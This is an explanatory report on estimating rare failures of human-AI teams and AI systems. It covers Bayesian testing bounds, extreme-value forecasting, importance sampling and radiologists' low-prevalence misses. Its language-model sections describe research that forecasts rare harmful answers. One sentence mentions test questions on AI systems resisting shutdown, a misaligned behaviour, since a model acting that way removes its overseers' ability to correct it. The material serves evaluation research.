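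Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and engineers can test one every tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure drops to 1.3 years. An AI that reads X-rays may qualify, if someone knows the right answers. A human-AI team doesn't qualify, because the person can't work thousands of times faster than usual without changing how they decide.

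Most studies of human-AI teams have less extreme goals. At one minute per X-ray, 30,000 X-rays take 500 hours to read, which several radiologists could share. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Testing can therefore establish that a team's failure rate is moderately low, with considerable effort, but not that it is extremely low.

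Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues report that American drivers had about 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, it takes 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe. It takes about 5 billion miles, with some fatalities along the way, to show that they are 20% safer.

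### Combining tests with earlier evidence

These calculations don't use anything people know about a system before testing it. A *Bayesian* analysis includes that knowledge as a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and then updates it with the results. The choice of prior matters a great deal when failures are rare. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% starts out equally likely, then after n cases without a failure, the chance that the next n will also have none is only about 50%. Zhao and colleagues warn that a mathematically convenient prior can add unjustified assumptions.

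Their alternative is *conservative Bayesian inference*. Assessors state only what their evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. The analysis then uses the prior that gives the least favorable result among all those consistent with that statement.

Let p be the rate that the assessors want to rule out, ε their lower goal, and θ their confidence before the test that the system meets the goal. If the test finds no failures, the least favorable prior gives a probability of θ to a failure rate of exactly ε. It gives the remaining 1 − θ to a rate just above p, because a system that only narrowly misses the target is the hardest unacceptable system to detect. The confidence after n cases is

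θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving gives approximately

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The table shows the results when the goal is a failure rate 100 times lower than the rate to rule out. The mileages for 10% and 90% are from Zhao and colleagues, and the others come from the formula.

| Confidence before the test | Miles without a fatality, to match human drivers | Cases without a failure, to rule out 1 in 10,000 |
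|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 52,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 30,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |
| Rule of three | 275 million | 30,000 |

Strong earlier evidence reduces the number of test cases by three-quarters, but with weak evidence this method needs more cases than the rule of three does. The two methods require about the same number when confidence before the test is about 50%. If that confidence is already 95%, the formula requires no testing, so the conclusion depends entirely on the earlier evidence.

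This answers Butler and Finelli, but it may not help most human-AI teams much. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simple safety systems, such as one that stops a car, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. A similar safeguard in a hospital might be a fixed rule that sends every child with certain symptoms for an ultrasound, whatever the radiologist and the AI conclude. Without such a safeguard, it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that a team fails less than once in a million cases, because nobody can verify a radiologist's response to a misleading prompt the way an engineer verifies a braking system.

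The advantage also disappears if failures occur. With 43 fatal crashes, the conservative method requires about 79 billion miles to support a claim that the classical method can support with 5 billion. Under the least favorable prior in this case, a car that meets the goal almost never crashes, so the crashes are strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

Updates to the AI also make rare failures harder to estimate. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the company then changes its software. If the assessors are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles of testing. If they are only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the original test. The tool in the Penda trial ran on GPT-4o, but a hospital adopting it today would probably use a newer model. Clinicians might also respond differently to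 the new model, so confidence that it is more accurate isn't enough.

A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) use assessors' partial beliefs to derive the lowest probability that software will handle a given number of future cases without failing. The prior that gives this probability differs from the one that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit. Zhao and colleagues show that assessing one claim with the worst-case prior for another gives an overly optimistic answer.

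Like the rule of three, these calculations assume independent cases, and Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case in which a conservative assessor who can't rule out correlation between tests can eventually lose confidence as successes accumulate without a failure. A long run of successes could come from an excellent system, or from a mediocre one whose tests are so alike that one success makes the next almost certain. A hospital that tests a team on thousands of similar X-rays would need to include different kinds of cases to tell these explanations apart.

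## Can extreme-value theory predict failures not yet seen?

A study with no serious failures can still contain information about them if some cases came close. *Extreme-value theory* is the branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how often even larger ones will occur. Road-safety researchers use it to predict crashes from near misses. They film traffic and measure time-to-collision, the number of seconds two vehicles had left before they would have hit each other. A time of zero is a crash. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a 2026 review, points out that counting near misses doesn't by itself show how likely a crash is. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) flips the sign of the time so that higher values mean more danger, then fits a curve to the near misses and extends it to zero.

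Near misses are much more common than disasters, so the same approach could let a study of a human-AI team use far fewer cases. It works only if researchers can measure how close a case came to disaster, and if future disasters resemble the near misses.

### Two ways to model the largest losses

The *block maxima* approach divides the losses into equal blocks, such as 20 blocks of 100 cases, and keeps only the largest loss in each. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns what happens as the blocks grow. If the distribution of the largest loss, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable form, that form must be a *generalized extreme value distribution*:

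P(largest loss in a block ≤ x) ≈ exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location of the distribution and s sets its spread. The *shape parameter* ξ (xi) controls how quickly larger losses become rarer.

The other approach uses *excesses over a threshold*. It keeps every loss above a high threshold u and models how far each one exceeds it. By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, under the same condition, these excesses come closer to a *generalized Pareto distribution* as the threshold rises. For a loss L that is above u, the chance of exceeding u by more than y is

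P(L − u > y | L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ is in the same units as the loss, and ξ is the same shape parameter as before.

Block maxima wastes data because it drops the second-worst loss in the study if the worst one is in the same block. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes a comparison on freeway lane changes in which the threshold approach predicted crashes better than block maxima, although the prediction errors were relatively high.

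### What the shape parameter means

If ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so the probability of exceeding a loss falls to about 37% of its previous value with each additional σ. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and very large losses are much more common than when ξ is 0. The variance is infinite once ξ reaches 0.5, and the mean and CVaR are infinite once it reaches 1.

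Small differences in ξ can determine whether a disaster looks possible. Suppose that a traffic study counts an encounter as a near miss when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a collision, and that σ is 0.3 seconds. The fitted curve predicts a crash in about one near miss in 150 if ξ is 0, about one in 1,000 if ξ is −0.1, and none if ξ is −0.2.

Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, give the formulas for VaR and CVaR. If f is the share of cases with a loss above u, and the tail fraction α is smaller than f, then

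VaR = u + (σ/ξ) × [(f/α)^ξ − 1]

CVaR = u + (VaR − u + σ) / (1 − ξ)

The first formula comes from multiplying f by the generalized Pareto probability, setting the result equal to α and solving for the loss. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes u + σ × ln(f/α). The second formula adds the average excess beyond VaR to VaR itself and holds only if ξ is below 1.

### How far the extrapolation can move

Imagine a hospital that records treatment delays for 2,000 patients whose scans its radiologists read with AI help. Each hour of delay is a loss of 1. One hundred patients, or 5%, waited more than 10 hours, so u is 10 and f is 0.05. With σ at 4 hours, the formulas give these delays in hours:

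| Shape ξ | VaR at 1% | CVaR at 1% | VaR at 0.01% | CVaR at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15.5 | 17.9 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| 0 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 34.9 | 38.9 |
| 0.2 | 17.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 | 76.6 |
| 0.4 | 19.0 | 31.7 | 120.1 | 200.2 |

The hospital's data include 20 patients in the worst 1%, and the four values of VaR at that level are within four hours of each other. The worst 0.01% is one patient in 10,000, but the data cover only 2,000 patients. At that level, VaR ranges from one day to five, and CVaR from one day to more than eight.

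The hospital couldn't easily tell which row is right. With 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√100, or 0.12 if ξ is 0.2. A 95% interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.44, which includes three of the four rows. The table exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a higher estimate of ξ usually comes with a lower estimate of σ. But even if σ changes to keep the average excess at 5 hours, VaR at 0.01% rises from 41 hours when ξ is 0 to 93 when it is 0.4.

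The threshold also has to be high enough to exclude ordinary losses, which don't follow the generalized Pareto formula, but low enough to leave enough losses to fit. Troop and colleagues derive a correction that allows a lower threshold and made CVaR estimates more accurate in their simulations. The correction applies only to heavy tails, with ξ between 0 and 1. A study without such a correction should at least show its results for several thresholds.

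### Forecasting the riskiest query to a language model

Language models suit this kind of forecasting because researchers can give a model the same query thousands of times. A single answer is either harmful or harmless, but the probability of a harmful answer ranges from 0 to 1, so it shows how close a query came to causing harm even when every answer in the test was safe.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast how dangerous the riskiest query in a large deployment would be. Their *Gumbel-tail method* has five steps:

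1. For each of m evaluation queries, find the probability p of a bad output.
2. Convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The i-th highest of m scores has a rarity of about i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line through those ten points: log(rarity) = a × score + b.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set the rarity to 1/n. The forecast score is −(log n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−score)).

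Suppose that the line through the top ten of 1,000 queries rises by one point of score for each tenfold increase in rarity:

| Rarity of query | Score | Probability of a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 69% |

A deployment of 100,000 queries would probably include one that usually produces a bad output, even though no query in the evaluation was likely to.

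Fitting a straight line means assuming that ξ is 0 on the score scale, which makes the extreme value distribution a *Gumbel distribution*. This avoids estimating ξ from ten points, but the forecasts will be wrong if the true tail bends. Jones and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy to how language models improve during training. The analogy is suggestive but not proof, and the accuracy of the method's predictions is a better argument for using it.

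### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 AI-written queries for each. The researchers made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries. They checked forecasts about the riskiest query against sets of up to 90,000 queries, and forecasts about the chance of any harmful output against larger simulated sets. They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries.

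| Average error, in powers of ten | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

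Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5, whereas using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast was off by a factor of three. The error may be smaller in this test partly because the probabilities were higher, and a probability can't exceed 1.

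The extreme-value method did not always predict more accurately than the log-normal method. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown, its average error for single questions was 0.05 on the 0-to-1 probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When the researchers combined the probabilities from ten questions, its error was 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the log-normal method.

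### Forecasts for unseen wordings

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of any harmful answer, using importance sampling to keep the number of answers manageable. They started with 309 harmful requests and had another model rewrite each in 25 ways, which gave 7,725 queries. They randomly assigned 30% of the queries, about 2,300, to an evaluation set and treated the rest, about 5,400, as the deployment.

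Their forecast is the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above some level τ. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries at or below that level, then

chance of at least one above τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one evaluation query in 1,000 is above τ, a deployment of 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one such query. Angell and colleagues report that the forecasts reliably matched the deployment set at different risk levels. They show this in a graph and give no average error, so it's hard to compare the forecasts' accuracy with that of the Gumbel-tail method.

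This was also an easier test. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, while Jones and colleagues often forecast for sets 100 times as large. A random split of the rewrites would put some versions of almost every request in both sets, so nearly all of the deployment set would be new wordings of requests already evaluated. Angell and colleagues cite extreme-value theory, but they use the observed risks directly and don't extrapolate the tail beyond them. If no evaluation query has a risk above τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is 0% for a deployment of any size.

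In their results on wording, one request had a 0.02% chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Qwen2.5-7B, but the riskiest of its 25 rewrites had a 45% chance. Cases in a team study may also carry very different risks even if they look equivalent to the researcher, and a study with only one version of each case would miss this.

### When extrapolation fails

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that the tail stays straight and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast tends to be too low if the tail is heavier than a straight line implies, and too high if it is lighter. It also shows that leaving a dangerous kind of query out of the evaluation set makes the forecast too low. Random variation in the top few scores adds error even when both assumptions hold.

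The errors can be large. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 language models on real user messages that a dataset had marked as toxic, and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest message was too low for all 11. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

They also built a test in which an AI agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps. Only about 0.15% of the grids contained traps, so a set of 96 grids had an 87% chance of having no traps at all, while a deployment of 1,920 would include about three grids with traps. Results from trap-free grids contain little information about how the agent handles traps, so fitting a better curve to them wouldn't solve the problem.

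The same could happen in a hospital. Suppose all the near misses in a study come from faint X-rays, but the worst failure in use comes from a software fault that attaches the AI's prompt to the wrong child's X-ray. Even a perfect model of how radiologists read faint X-rays would not predict that fault.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the AI so that its worst failures follow the line. In their two main tests, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 and reduced the worst-case risk. Developers could train a team's AI this way, but the team's failures also depend on the person, so making the AI more predictable may not make the team more predictable.

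### Has anyone tried this with human-AI teams?

The closest work is on driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the test driving that driver-assistance systems need. It describes research by Åsljung and colleagues, who predicted collisions from how close vehicles came to colliding in everyday driving. The predictions agreed with accident statistics and required far less driving than a test that counts collisions. However, they depended heavily on the measure of closeness used, and Betschinske and colleagues found no established criteria for choosing one.

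Extreme-value models can also account for differences between people. Cavadas, Lima Azevedo and colleagues (2018), in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, used a driving simulator to estimate the joint probability of head-on and rear-end collisions when drivers overtake, and included the characteristics of each driver and road in the model. A similar model could include a radiologist's experience and the quality of an X-ray.

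No study seems to have used extreme-value theory to forecast rare failures in AI-assisted decisions, though the medical literature may contain an exception. Schwarzer and Niekum believe their grid experiment was the first to apply the Gumbel-tail framework to anything other than a language model, and the experiment involved no people.

### Why typical team studies don't have the right data

Most team studies record whether a decision was right or give it one of a few severity grades. Team B from the earlier examples has losses of only 0, 1 and 100. With a threshold of 1, every excess is 99, so there is no curve to fit. The only unknown is how often a loss of 100 occurs, which researchers can learn only by counting.

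Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Discrete Extremes*, explain that the generalized Pareto distribution is continuous and so doesn't allow ties. They propose two alternative distributions for whole-number data, which did better in simulations with many ties. These distributions would suit a loss such as days in hospital, but they assume a scale with no upper limit, so they don't solve the problem of severity grades.

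The top grade can also cover outcomes of very different severity. If the scale ends at "death of the patient", an AI error that kills one person gets the same grade as one that a hospital repeats on 50 patients before anyone notices. Fitting a curve to the grades can't recover that difference, so the researchers would need to count the people harmed.

Tail estimates are less reliable when the sample is small or the same reader handles many cases. The intensive-care experiment had ten patients, so the "ten highest" losses would be all of them. NOHARM had 100 base cases, so its ten highest would be the top tenth, which may not be far enough into the tail for either theorem to be a good guide. The usual formulas also assume independent cases. If one careless reader produced most of the worst losses in a study, the fitted tail would mainly describe that reader, and the tail could be very different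 at a hospital with other readers.

Teams also change after the study ends. If clinicians check the AI's advice less carefully as they come to trust it, the chance of failure rises on many cases at once, and the old forecast becomes too low. A change in the mix of cases can be just as damaging. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two sets of cases are almost identical by standard statistical measures, their worst scores can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts with data from actual use, which would help with gradual changes but not sudden ones.

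### What researchers would need to measure

The simplest improvement is to record losses on a continuous scale with no upper limit, such as hours of delay before treatment or how many times larger a prescribed dose was than the correct one. Hospitals may already have these data. The losses would still have to reflect harm, since an extra hour could be trivial for one patient and fatal for another.

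Researchers could also measure how close a correct decision came to being wrong. For example, radiologists could rate their suspicion from 0 to 100 and recall every patient above 30. Recalling a patient with cancer who was rated 32 would be a near miss. As in the driving research, the forecast would depend on the choice of measure, and it would cover only failures that develop gradually along that scale. It might not cover tumors that a radiologist never notices, because those patients might be rated 0.

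The nearest equivalent to the language-model studies would be to have many people judge each case with the AI's help and estimate its probability of failure from how often they are wrong. This would take a lot of people. If the true probability is 0.1%, there is a 95% chance that 50 readers would all be right, and the case would look perfectly safe. Chance also inflates the highest estimated failure rates, just as the unluckiest of many equally good clinicians can look worse than the rest, so a curve fitted to those estimates might reflect chance more than real differences in risk. Researchers would need a statistical model to separate the two, and the forecast would also depend on that model.

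A forecast could also take more readings than testing for failures directly. Having 50 people each read 1,000 X-rays takes 50,000 readings, while 30,000 cases without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. The forecast does need far fewer X-rays with known answers, which could matter for a rare disease. It estimates how likely the riskiest case is to go wrong but not how much harm would follow, so a study would still have to score severity separately.

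For now, extreme-value theory seems most promising for continuous losses from routine care, because researchers can check its forecasts on cases they held back. Suppose the hospital with 2,000 recorded delays collects another 18,000. It could use the first 2,000 to predict the delay that one patient in 1,000 exceeds, then count how many of the new patients exceed it. If the prediction is right, about 18 should. If 60 do, the hospital shouldn't trust the same curve for one patient in 100,000. If the count is close to 18, the curve is supported at one in 1,000, but its prediction for one in 100,000 still depends on the tail keeping the same shape.

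## Can rare failures be found with fewer cases?

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 randomly drawn cases. Most of those will be cases the team was almost certain to get right. Researchers can learn more from each case by testing mainly where failures are likely, then reweighting the results to match real use.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Suppose that 1% of a hospital's X-rays are faint. A team makes a serious error on 9% of the faint X-rays and 0.01% of the others, so its overall rate of serious errors is about 0.1%. A random sample of 10,000 X-rays would include only about 100 faint ones, even though faint X-rays account for nine-tenths of the errors.

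*Importance sampling* draws cases from a different mix and corrects for this afterward. With n cases, the estimate is

mean loss ≈ (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ) / n

Each L is the loss in one case, and w is that case's weight, which is how common that kind of case is in real use divided by how common it is in the test. If faint X-rays make up 1% of real use but half the test, each faint one has a weight of 1% / 50% = 0.02, and each ordinary one has a weight of 99% / 50% = 1.98. Suppose every error counts as 1, and in 10,000 test cases the team makes 450 errors on faint X-rays and one on an ordinary X-ray. The estimate is (450 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 10,000 = 0.11%.

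Researchers can also fix in advance how many cases to take from each group, or *stratum*. This is *stratified sampling*, and with two strata the variance of the estimated error rate is

variance = W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

Here W is a stratum's share of real cases, p is its error rate and n is the number of cases tested.

| Design for 10,000 X-rays | Faint | Ordinary | Errors expected | Standard error, in points | Random X-rays needed for the same precision |
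|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 | 9,900 | 10 | 0.032 | 10,000 |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 450 | 0.015 | 47,000 |
| Best split | 2,240 | 7,760 | 203 | 0.013 | 61,000 |

The best split, called *Neyman allocation*, makes each stratum's share of the test proportional to its share of patients (W) times the standard deviation of its losses. It still assigns more than three-quarters of the readings to ordinary X-rays, because a small mistake in estimating their error rate applies to 99% of patients. Testing only faint X-rays would give a precise-looking estimate of 0.09% that leaves out a tenth of the errors.

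This method reduces the number of X-rays that must be read, but finding 2,240 faint ones still means searching about 224,000 images. Software that measures brightness could do most of that search. The same weights can be used to calculate CVaR. Researchers rank the cases by loss, select the worst ones until their weights add up to a share α of the total, and take the weighted average of their losses.

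### Rare harmful answers from a language model

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure how often language models give harmful answers. Checking a single answer per request is a poor way to measure this rate. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

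To avoid sampling that many answers, they altered a copy of each model so that it gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from the copy and weighted each answer by the original's probability of giving it, divided by the copy's. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 times and the copy does so one time in five. About 100 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005, so the estimated rate for the original is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

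The copy must stay fairly similar to the original, or a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose an alteration that kept the estimates stable. Their method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they report estimating probabilities near 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. But they checked the method against 10,000 plain samples per request, which at that probability would contain only one harmful answer on average. They also left out requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful answers. The evidence is therefore stronger for probabilities around 1 in 1,000 than for rarer ones.

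The method requires access to the model's weights. It also relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. If that judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, its mistakes are ten times as common as a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

Nobody can calculate the probability of a radiologist's decision in this way, so researchers can't compute such weights for the human member of a team. They could still use the method to find an AI's rare bad outputs and estimate how often these occur, then show those outputs to people.

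### Choosing which steps to test

To estimate CVaR as accurately as possible, Bourigault and colleagues divide a test budget among the steps of a longer process. In one experiment, a language model answers a multiple-choice question and then reviews its answer up to five times. Each review prompt contains the latest answer and the model's confidence in it. Ten possible answers and nine confidence levels give 90 possible review prompts, and the opening question makes 91. A complete run uses at most six of these prompts, but researchers can write any of the 91 and sample the model's reply.

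For each prompt, the method calculates an influence, σ, the typical amount by which one reply changes the CVaR estimate. It is high when the replies vary and the variation affects how bad the worst runs are. A prompt with n queries adds about σ²/n to the variance of the estimate, so the variance is lowest when each prompt's share of the queries is proportional to its σ, which is Neyman allocation again. If two prompts have influences of 1 and 3, they get 25% and 75% of the queries, and the variance is 20% lower than with an even split.

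The gain can be much larger. In an example constructed by Bourigault and colleagues, ten steps occur equally often and have the same mean and variance, but only one affects the tail. Putting almost the whole budget into that step reduces the variance of the estimate to a tenth of what an even split gives.

Researchers don't know the influences in advance, so they estimate them from a small pilot, which may miss a rare outcome. If a prompt has a 2% chance of a disastrous reply, 20 pilot queries have a 67% chance of containing none, and the prompt may then look harmless and get too few further queries. As a safeguard, every prompt gets a minimum share of the queries. An "anchored" version also averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often runs reach each prompt. Each prompt then gets at least half of what either design would give it, so the variance is at most about twice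 that of the better design. The safeguard can still fail if a dangerous step is rarely reached and looks harmless in the pilot.

The method needed the anchor. With six calls per run and 400 queries per prompt, the unanchored version had a larger squared error than an even split for two of the six models. The anchored version's error was 6% to 9% of the even split's for all six. An even split is a weak baseline, though, because it probably uses many queries on prompts that runs seldom reach.

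A better comparison is with an equally cautious design that targets the mean. When the scoring heavily penalized confident mistakes, the tail-based design was clearly more accurate in 23 of 24 comparisons on the multiple-choice questions. On questions about financial reports, it was clearly less accurate in 15 of 16, because failures were often so rare that CVaR moved with the mean. The researchers suggest using the pilot to measure how far the two designs differ, on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier, and targeting the tail only if the median difference is at least 0.21. This rule chose a design at least as good as the other in 141 of 148 comparisons.

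These experiments could start from any step because each prompt contained everything the model needed and no record of earlier steps. A radiologist's response to a prompt, however, may depend on the hundreds before it.

### Joint activity testing

*Joint activity testing*, the method behind the intensive-care experiment, uses targeted sampling in tests with people. Researchers show participants strong, mediocre and poor AI output, and analyze the results for each separately. Its developers, writing in AI Frontiers, argue that tests of the AI alone don't show how its output changes human decisions. They acknowledge that their tests require considerable planning and expertise, and cost more than automated tests of an AI. They are developing a guide to simpler analysis and software to make the tests faster.

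When failures are rare, forcing them may be the only practical way to study responses to them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) examined how language models explain a tool's failures. At the three rarest failure rates (1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000), random sampling produced no failures, so a second run had to force them.

To predict the error rate in real use, researchers also need to know how often each kind of output occurs, which they can measure by running the AI on many cases without human participants. Suppose participants make serious errors on 2% of cases with good output and 40% of cases with poor output, and 1% of real cases have poor output. The predicted error rate in use is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 2.4%.

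This assumes that people would respond to a poor output the same way after seeing 99 good ones. If they made errors on 60% of poor outputs, the overall rate would rise only to 2.6%, but joint failures would be 50% more common. Reweighting corrects for how often each kind of case occurs, but not for changes in people's behavior caused by the test's unusual mix of cases.

### People miss more when targets are rare

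*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this higher miss rate for rare targets the *low-prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, 50 of them showing cancer, into the routine work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session. The images carried computer prompts, so the radiologists were working in human-AI teams.

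| | Routine work, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in routine work, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those. Reweighting the laboratory data alone to a population with 0.3% cancer prevalence would leave the predicted miss rate at 12%.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and different radiologists did most of the routine readings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't easily explain the result, since people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. They add that an experiment varying only prevalence is nearly impossible, because clinicians would immediately notice if half their patients had cancer.

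People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change significantly (g = 0.13). The shift was larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right. Smaller studies also tended to find larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller. Few of the studies tested prevalence below 1%, which is the range for cancer screening.

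If the threshold were the only thing that changed, researchers could partly correct for it by asking readers in the laboratory to rate their suspicion, then finding the threshold that produces the hospital's actual rate of false alarms. The Evans figures suggest that this might not be enough. Under the standard bell-curve model, a threshold change that reduces false alarms from 27% to 20% would raise misses from 12% to about 17%, well short of the observed 30%. Some of the gap could be chance, since there were only 50 cancers, and attention may explain part of it too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare ones to wandering attention.

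### People also adapt to how often the AI fails

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, asked 24 adults to handle two flight tasks while supervising an automated system that corrected faults in a third. For some participants, the system caught a constant 56% or 88% of the faults. For the others, it alternated between those levels every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating system soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with a constant system caught far fewer. There was no significant difference between the two constant levels.

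A test that mixes strong and poor AI output could keep people alert in the same way and make them look better at catching errors than they would be with a consistently good system. The comparison isn't exact, because the alternating system changed every ten minutes, while a joint activity test may change from case to case.

Other experiments suggest that workload matters at least as much. When monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people caught failures very efficiently whatever the system's reliability. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected failures about equally well at each level of reliability, but did worse under a high workload. They watched all three displays during the same task, so they may have judged the system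 as a whole. By contrast, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they worked without automation.

The evidence is therefore mixed on whether a higher failure rate by itself makes people more vigilant. A study that includes too many failures can also stop people from benefiting from the AI. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* puts the threshold below which automation may be worse than none at roughly 70% to 75% reliability. An AI that is wrong in half of a test's cases is only 50% reliable, well below that threshold.

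The test also needs to present the AI's output as the hospital would. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer targets overall when they searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's prompts than when the prompts appeared immediately.

### Seeding known cases into routine work

Seeding cases, as in the hospital half of the Evans experiment, is also a practical way to measure rare failures. The 50 cancers seeded there gave a miss rate of 30%, with a standard error of about 6.5 points. At the natural rate of 0.3%, collecting 50 cancers would take about 17,000 mammograms, plus follow-up to discover the ones readers missed. Researchers could also attach deliberately wrong AI prompts to seeded cases, which a hospital couldn't ethically do with real patients' images.

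Seeding assumes that people treat the seeded cases as real and that those cases resemble the ones the hospital worries about. None of the radiologists reported recognizing a seeded case, although the researchers told them a case was seeded if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. The process took a lot of work because each case needed a fictitious name and records, and the researchers had to keep it out of official reporting.

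Seeded cases must also be few enough not to change how people work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 known targets to 250 ordinary trials, with feedback on the known ones, helped the students find more of the ordinary targets. In a second experiment, with two possible targets, seeding only one improved detection of that letter but not the other. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, so withholding feedback wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

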